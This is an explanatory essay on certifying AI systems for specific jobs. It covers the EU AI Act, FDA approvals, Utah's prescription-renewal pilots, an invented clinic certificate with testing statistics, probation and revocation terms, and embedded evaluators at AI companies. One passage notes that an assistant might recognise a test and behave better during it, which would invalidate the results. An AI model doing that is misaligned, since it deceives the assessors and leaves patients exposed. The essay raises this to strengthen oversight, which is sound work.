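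BSI, a long-established standards body, now also offers these audits (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), as does Sensiba. More auditors could bring more scrutiny, or they could compete to be the most lenient. AIUC could help buyers judge which is happening by publishing how many agents fail on their first attempt, what the failures were, and how often certified agents later cause harm, none of which buyers can learn from the number of certificates.

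### Approval by purpose in public law

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 depend on a system's intended purpose, which the law defines as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". For example, a program that sorts job applications is high-risk, but few of these duties may apply when the same underlying model suggests recipes. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, and a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment.

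However, providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. Europe has therefore defined the uses more carefully than the way systems are tested for them. A certificate from an outside body can last four or five years, depending on the kind of system. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late, which fits the British finding that certification tends to come after agreed ways of testing.

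Medical regulators have more experience of approving software for a narrow job. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. The FDA approved it only for use with a specified camera, on adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this damage. In its trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software detected about 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild damage and cleared about 90 per cent of those without it.

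Such a permission applies to the product wherever a clinic uses it as described, so a clinic need not run its own trial. The argument for testing locally is that software can do badly in a new place. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported on a system that the hospital software company Epic sold to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The FDA had not cleared this system, so the case isn't evidence that cleared products fail in this way, but differences in patients, records and the definition of an outcome can affect them too.

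California limits driverless cars by place and conditions. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. A company must state where and in what conditions its cars are designed to drive. In October 2023 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The suspension covered the whole fleet, which made sense because the cars ran the same software.

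### Licensing a system as if it were a worker

Utah is considering what could replace its temporary agreements. One option in the slides for the medical board is modeled on how doctors qualify. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing agency would then monitor the system's conduct as it does a doctor's. The other options are to treat AI as an assistant under a doctor's supervision, to require something like a clinical trial, or to regulate the system throughout its life, checking for changes in its performance.

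The engineer Missy Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, made a similar argument in a 2019 book chapter about adapting the licensing examinations of human drivers and pilots to autonomous systems. A driving examiner never sees how a new driver handles most of the situations the driver will meet, so the examiner relies partly on abilities that people share, such as recognising a child whatever the child is wearing. An examiner cannot safely assume that a machine has these abilities, so an examination for a driverless car would also have to test basic perception.

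A medical licence also legally allows a newly qualified dermatologist to do a great deal of medicine, relying on professional judgement, colleagues and the threat of a lawsuit to stay within their competence. An AI system may not recognise where its competence ends. Copying the residency but not the broad licence would avoid this problem. Nolla's app, for instance, could progress from acne to eczema only after doctors had supervised it on eczema.

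Georgios Bakirtzis and colleagues have proposed a general form of this process for autonomous systems, called dynamic certification. An assessor would approve a system for particular uses in particular contexts, then add or remove these combinations as evidence came in. Utah's new rule for Doctronic works much like this. Doctronic earns more freedom with one group of drugs while its handling of another stays under full review.

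Gradual expansion is risky because each small step can seem reasonable. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who also advises Utah's programme, told reporters that a narrow approval can soon lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone intended (Stanford Law School, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list. The best protection is probably to require that each new use be supported by evidence from that use, however well the system has done elsewhere.

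### The case for approving the model

Testing every system for every job would be expensive. If a doctor took ten minutes over each of Doctronic's 2,250 renewals, the reviews would take 375 hours, for one product in one state. When Utah's officials wrote their slides, they had about 40 more pilot proposals and were asking the medical board for help with them. Small companies would struggle most to afford such tests. If regulators demanded a full examination for every minor variation, some useful systems would never reach users, and assessors might rush.

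Evidence about a whole class of systems can also reveal rarer problems. Suppose ten clinics each check 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors. By the rule of three, each clinic alone can rule out only error rates above 1.2 per cent. If all ten use the same system on similar patients, their combined 2,500 renewals rule out rates above 0.12 per cent. Issuing ten separate certificates without sharing the results would waste most of that information.

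Some dangers hardly depend on the approved use. A certificate for an acne app does not stop someone from using the same model elsewhere to plan a cyberattack or design a weapon. AIUC-1 calls for safeguards against such misuse in each agent, and an extra barrier may help. But a firm that rents a model to answer customers' questions is poorly equipped to find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The developer can test for this once, with specialists and full access, and restrict the model for every customer. If the developer instead publishes the model for anyone to download, a regulator may not be able to intervene when it is later deployed.

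These are good reasons to assess models, but they don't weaken the argument for testing the finished system. A model developer's tests could not have shown how Doctronic's program handles an out-of-date pill bottle, or whether a pharmacist in rural Utah can reach a doctor when a renewal looks wrong.

### Dividing the work between two levels

European law already has rules at both levels, as aviation does. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. It places separate duties on developers of high-risk systems.

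An AI developer could test a model for dangerous abilities, resistance to attack and common faults, and give the results to everyone who builds on it. The assessor of a finished system would then concentrate on what the builder had added and on the job the system would do. An accounting firm's invoice assistant might need only a short test with the firm's own invoices and permissions. A system that issues prescriptions would need more testing, because a mistake could injure someone before anybody noticed.

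This saves money only if the assessor can rely on the developer's evidence about the model. If a builder adds a tool or removes a safeguard, the developer's results may no longer apply, so the developer would have to state which settings it tested. Users also have to be able to report faults, so that a hospital that finds a model misreading doses can warn the developer and other hospitals.

Each assessor might also assume that the other has done the difficult part. Utah's pilots carry some of this risk. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's case. Utah's doctors can judge whether a renewal suits the patient, but 250 renewals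 are too few to reveal a fault that appears once in 10,000. The state has itself suggested an FDA evaluation followed by a supervised residency, which would make somebody responsible for looking for such faults.

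## Setting the terms of a certificate

An assessor who certifies one AI system for one job has to decide what the system may do, how much testing is enough and what will end that permission. This section uses an invented certificate for an AI assistant that renews routine prescriptions at a single clinic, much as the Utah pilot does across a state. The clinic gets about 100 renewal requests each working day, or about 25,000 in a year of 250 working days.

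### What the assistant may do

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose that every certificate define an "operational envelope", the limits an agent must work within. The envelope lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety rules it must never break and the regulations that apply. It also sets the agent's level of independence. At level 0 a person approves every action, at level 2 the agent acts within its limits and asks for help when unsure, and at level 3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. In their example, a bank's compliance agent may report a suspicious transaction but may not approve a loan, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them.

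An envelope for the clinic's assistant might look like this.

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One dated model version, with its instructions, drug list, safety filters and connection to patient records |
| Job | Renewing an existing prescription at the same dose for up to 90 days |
| Drugs | 40 drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and thyroid disease |
| Patients | Adults whom one of the clinic's doctors has seen in the past year |
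| Permitted actions | Read the record, ask set questions, issue the renewal, pass the case to a doctor |
| Excluded cases | Pregnancy, a hospital stay in the past 30 days, an overdue blood test, any new symptom |
| Supervision | A named doctor on duty whenever the assistant is running |
| Independence | Level 0 during the first stage of probation, level 2 afterwards |

The exclusions protect patients only if the assistant recognises who is excluded. A woman who has just learned she is pregnant may not have told the clinic, so the assistant has to ask, and the test has to include patients the assistant should turn away.

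The assessor must also define a failure, which here is a dangerous renewal, one that two doctors agree could seriously harm the patient. Needless referrals to a doctor are a nuisance, and the assessor counts them separately. Tuan and Sanyal instead use one overall pass rate. They approve agents that pass at least 95 per cent of their test scenarios, have a person review those that pass 80 to 95 per cent, and reject the rest. That would be a poor rule for the clinic, because if 4 per cent of the test patients were pregnant, the assistant could renew a harmful drug for every one of them and still be approved.

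### How many clean trials are enough

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the plausible failure rate after a run of clean trials. If the assistant makes a dangerous error on a proportion *p* of requests, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

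The next table shows how many failures could still occur if the true rate were as high as this limit.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a year at the clinic | Failures a day in a service with 10,000 daily uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 250 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, but a clean test can't show this. To show that the clinic should expect at most one dangerous renewal a year, the assessor would need 75,000 clean trials, which is three years of the clinic's requests. For a busier clinic, the assessor would need more trials, but the number would still equal three years of that clinic's requests.

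A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per cent, or one dangerous error in 1,000 requests, and the assistant makes one in 3,000. It has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. The assessor could allow one failure, but would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same limit, and the assistant's chance of passing would rise only to 53 per cent. The assessor has to choose the number of trials in advance, because otherwise the vendor could keep asking for more until the results looked good.

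### How to choose the trials

These figures hold only if the trials are a fair sample of the job. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) sets out three requirements. The job description must be precise enough for outsiders to draw sample cases from it, the minimum performance must come from an analysis of the risks, and the test cases must be random, independent samples. The paper criticises the draft European AI Act for requiring a great deal of documentation but no such test. Doms worked for TÜV Austria, a certification company that could profit from more testing, but the statistical argument is standard.

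Nessler and colleagues also oppose fixed test sets for certification, because information about the cases eventually reaches the developers and influences the next version. At the clinic, the vendor would first hand over a finished version of the assistant. The assessor would then draw 3,000 of the past year's requests at random and replay them.

A random sample includes few of the patients who are easiest to harm. If 2 per cent of the clinic's patients are very frail, the sample will have about 60 of them, and 60 trials without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 5 per cent. Nessler and colleagues accept extra sampling from critical groups if the assessor corrects for it in the overall result. Testing another 1,000 requests from frail patients without a failure would lower the limit for that group to about 0.3 per cent.

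The assessor also has to construct cases, since last year's requests may not include every situation that a regulation covers. Tuan and Sanyal had a language model write test scenarios from a structured description of the rules in fields such as banking and healthcare. They want the scenarios for any certificate to cover at least 95 per cent of the applicable rules, but in their pilot this method covered only 48.3 per cent of a checklist of 125 requirements. Scenarios that the model built around imaginary customers covered 33.1 per cent.

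### When the calculation breaks down

Rewording each of 300 real requests ten times produces fewer than 3,000 independent trials, just as Kaplan's 180 questions counted as only 30. If the wording never affects whether the assistant makes a dangerous error, the limit stays at 1 per cent. If the wording matters somewhat, so that results for two versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 545 independent ones by a standard formula, and the limit falls to 0.55 per cent.

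A valid result can become out of date when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the assistant makes dangerous errors on 1 per cent of requests from frail patients and 0.01 per cent of requests from everyone else. If frail patients send 2 per cent of requests, the overall error rate is about 0.03 per cent. The clinic then takes over the care of several nursing homes, and frail patients now send 20 per cent of requests. The overall rate rises to about 0.21 per cent, seven times as high, even though the software has not changed.

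If the doctors who mark the test notice only half of the dangerous renewals, 3,000 trials in which they find none support a limit of 0.2 per cent, not 0.1. The calculation is invalid, however many trials there are, if the assistant recognises the test and behaves better during it, which is another reason to replay real requests.

### Evidence besides testing

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't justify relying on a system whose failures must be very rare. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Showing that an aircraft system fails at most once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. The clinic's standard is far lower, but they consider even a failure rate of one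 in 1,000 very hard to establish, because the conditions, the sample and the marking all have to be right.

Aircraft engineers need less testing because they also examine how a system works. They set out the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. If this examination makes them 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, then after *n* hours without a failure they can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours.

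Nobody can examine a large AI model closely enough to justify that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler "guards" that engineers can examine. The clinic's guard could be an ordinary program that a programmer can check line by line. It would block a prescription if the drug isn't on the list, the dose has changed or the patient's blood test is overdue.

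Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous error in 0.1 per cent of cases and the guard stops nine of every ten such errors. Dangerous errors then reach patients in only 0.01 per cent of cases, a rate that would take 30,000 clean trials to demonstrate by testing alone. But the guard will do less well on errors it can't interpret. It won't detect a patient's message that the tablets are causing fainting. If the patient's record contains the wrong dose, the assistant and the guard will both rely on it. A pharmacist who talks to the patient may catch either problem.

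An assurance case also starts with a search for hazards, in which engineers ask what would happen if each output were wrong, late or missing. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby would also ask whether the output is a lie. A renewal that waits in a queue over a holiday weekend could leave a patient without heart tablets. An assessor who counted only dangerous renewals would miss this hazard.

### Probation

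Confidence can also grow in steps. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which engineers first justify running a few copies for a short time, then use that experience to justify running more for longer. They concede that early users face a higher risk. The clinic can reduce this risk by having doctors check the assistant's work during probation.

After the 3,000 replayed requests, which affect no patients, a doctor would approve each renewal before the assistant issued it. This stage would last at least three months and cover about 6,000 requests. For the next three months, the assistant would issue renewals itself and a doctor would check each one the same day. After that, doctors would check a random 5 per cent of renewals.

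Each group of drugs should advance separately, as in Utah. If thyroid tablets account for 5 per cent of requests, the first three months will include only 300 thyroid renewals, enough to support a limit of 1 per cent. Reaching 3,000 would take two and a half years. The assessor could replay older thyroid requests to fill the gap, or the clinic could permanently require a doctor's approval for these renewals, which would be little work at five a day.

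Doctors may stop reading carefully after approving hundreds of good renewals in a row. The assessor should therefore mix in dangerous renewals for invented patients and count how many the doctors catch. This is like hiding real explosives for a detection dog to find during an ordinary shift. If the doctors catch 48 of 60, they are missing about a fifth of the dangerous renewals, so a clean record from probation is weaker evidence than it seems.

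### What ends or changes the permission

The clinic, the vendor and the assessor should agree on their responses before anything goes wrong. The thresholds here are examples.

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Three months of probation and 3,000 requests in a drug group, with no dangerous renewal | The group moves to same-day checks |
| Another three months with no dangerous renewal | The group moves to random checks |
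| The vendor wants to add a drug | The drug starts at the beginning, with its own replayed requests |
| One dangerous renewal, even if the patient was unharmed | The clinic tells the assessor within a day, and doctors again approve that drug group's renewals in advance |
| A second dangerous renewal with the same cause | The clinic suspends the assistant |
| In random checks, doctors dispute more than 5% of a month's decisions | The clinic checks four times as many and looks for the cause |
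| A material change to the assistant, the patients or the supervision | Doctors approve all renewals in advance until the assistant passes a new test |
| Twelve months since the last full test | The certificate expires |
| The clinic or vendor hides an incident or adds a permission without approval | The assessor revokes the certificate |

The rule for a single dangerous renewal is much stricter than the limit of 0.1 per cent, which would allow 25 a year. That limit reflects how much a test of practical size can show, not how many dangerous renewals a clinic should tolerate. But revoking the certificate after one error would go too far. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet of aircraft considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying and some repairs are imperfect. Staff also have a reason not to report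 an error if they expect one report to end the scheme.

Random rechecks can be slow to reveal a fault. Suppose a fault raises the rate of dangerous renewals to 1 per cent. Doctors who check five renewals a day would need 60 working days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous one. By then the assistant would have issued about 60 dangerous renewals. The clinic can catch a sudden fault sooner by replaying 300 old requests every night and comparing the assistant's decisions with answers that doctors have already agreed. It would then have about a 95 per cent chance of learning of the fault the next morning. The clinic still needs the random rechecks, because replays can't reveal a change in the patients.

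**Material change** is the hardest term to define. Under Tuan and Sanyal's rules, any change to an agent's code, model or underlying description of the regulations cancels its certificate. This is simple to enforce because a digital signature makes changes easy to detect, but a vendor that corrected a spelling mistake in a greeting would have to have the agent certified again. CDEI staff found a similar tension in cybersecurity, where a more detailed certificate generally stays valid for less time.

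The assessor could instead vary the size of the new test with the change. A change of greeting would need only the nightly replay. A new instruction or safety filter would need 300 fresh requests and two weeks in which doctors approve every renewal, while a new model would need the full 3,000. The assessor should classify each change, since the vendor has an interest in calling every change small. An urgent security repair could be installed at once if doctors approved renewals until the test was complete. Changes outside the software count too, including the nursing homes, a new records system or the departure of the supervising doctor.

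The certificate expires every year so that retesting can catch changes nobody noticed. If a supplier alters a hosted model without announcing it, or the clinic's patients gradually become older and sicker, testing on a new random sample should show the effect.

Suspension is credible only if the clinic can manage without the assistant. If the clinic has given its doctors other work and nobody is free to handle 100 requests a day, the managers will be reluctant to switch the assistant off, even if the certificate requires it. To check that the clinic can manage, the assessor could ask it to work without the assistant for one day every three months.

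### Who tests and who pays

The vendor wants the assistant to pass, and so does a clinic that has already bought it. AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators study models and safety practices rather than a product for one job, but their contracts are a useful guide to how independent a paid or invited assessor can be.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace and can require some redactions. It can't veto the team's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez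 Anthropic*, 2026).

The first results show how much a right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's contract let it disclose the redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know that they can't check the conclusions properly.

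OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four organisations that will assess the company's models and safeguards. One of them, Transluce, describes its contract in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will have six weeks of access and accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

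A second organisation, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months, by its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that few seem free to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships.

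Evaluators also face pressure when the company they evaluate pays them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR and Transluce refuse payment, which removes this pressure, but the company still controls access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and that the social ties between METR's staff and AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. The point about authority is hard to answer. The social ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that METR's findings are biased.

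In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they make few standard claims about loss of control over AI that anyone could verify. A certificate for a narrow job largely avoids this problem. If the job is renewing prescriptions, for example, doctors can check which renewals were dangerous and count them.

For the clinic, vendors could pay into a common fund whose staff choose the assessor. The assessor would receive the assistant's instructions and logs, and would publish the number of trials, the failures and the reasons for any redaction. Redactions should protect patients' records, not spare the vendor embarrassment. The assessor should also publish failed attempts at certification, or a vendor could try several assessors and advertise the only pass.

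### The cost of many certificates

If a doctor takes ten minutes to mark each replayed request, a full test of 3,000 takes 500 hours. Suppose the assistant saves the clinic's doctors three minutes on each of 25,000 renewals, or 1,250 hours a year. One full test a year still leaves a saving of 750 hours. But if the vendor also releases four new versions a year and each needs its own full test, the clinic needs five tests and 2,500 hours of marking, twice the time the assistant saves.

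With 40 clinics, separate full tests would take 100,000 hours a year, because each clinic would need a full test of every version. The assessors could reduce this by sharing evidence between clinics. They could run one full test of each version on requests from all the clinics, then add 300 local requests when a clinic joins and 50 after each update.

| | Separate tests | Shared test with local checks |
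|---|---|---|
| First certificates for 40 clinics | 20,000 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Four updates | 80,000 hours | 3,333 hours |
| Total for the year | 100,000 hours | 5,833 hours |
| Average for each clinic | 2,500 hours | 146 hours |

Random checks of 5 per cent, again at ten minutes per check, would add about 208 hours at each clinic. The assistant would still save more than two-thirds of the 1,250 hours in a normal year, but very little during probation.

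Clinics can share evidence about anything they have in common, such as the model's knowledge of drugs, the guard's code, the list of hazards and reports of past incidents, but each needs its own evidence about its records, patients and staff. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers in a trial at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test at a bank in another country might not have revealed this error.

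The cheaper scheme gives weaker protection against such local faults. If a fault exists only at one clinic, a clean result on 300 local requests can't rule out a failure rate below 1 per cent, and a clean result on 50 requests after an update can't rule out a rate below about 6 per cent. Each clinic would therefore depend more on its guard and on doctors' checks in the weeks after a change.

No clinic has the resources to study the underlying model. METR's report on Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and it answered one question about one company. Funding for this kind of work is growing, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over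 five years in building the capacity for it. A clinic's assessor could reuse the published results, but only for the model version and settings that the evaluators tested.

Small clinics would benefit most from sharing. A clinic with ten requests a day gets only 2,500 a year, fewer than a full test requires. The assistant would save its doctors at most 125 hours, so even 146 hours of testing would take more time than the assistant saves. Such a clinic might do better to keep the assistant at level 0, where it drafts renewals and a doctor approves every one.
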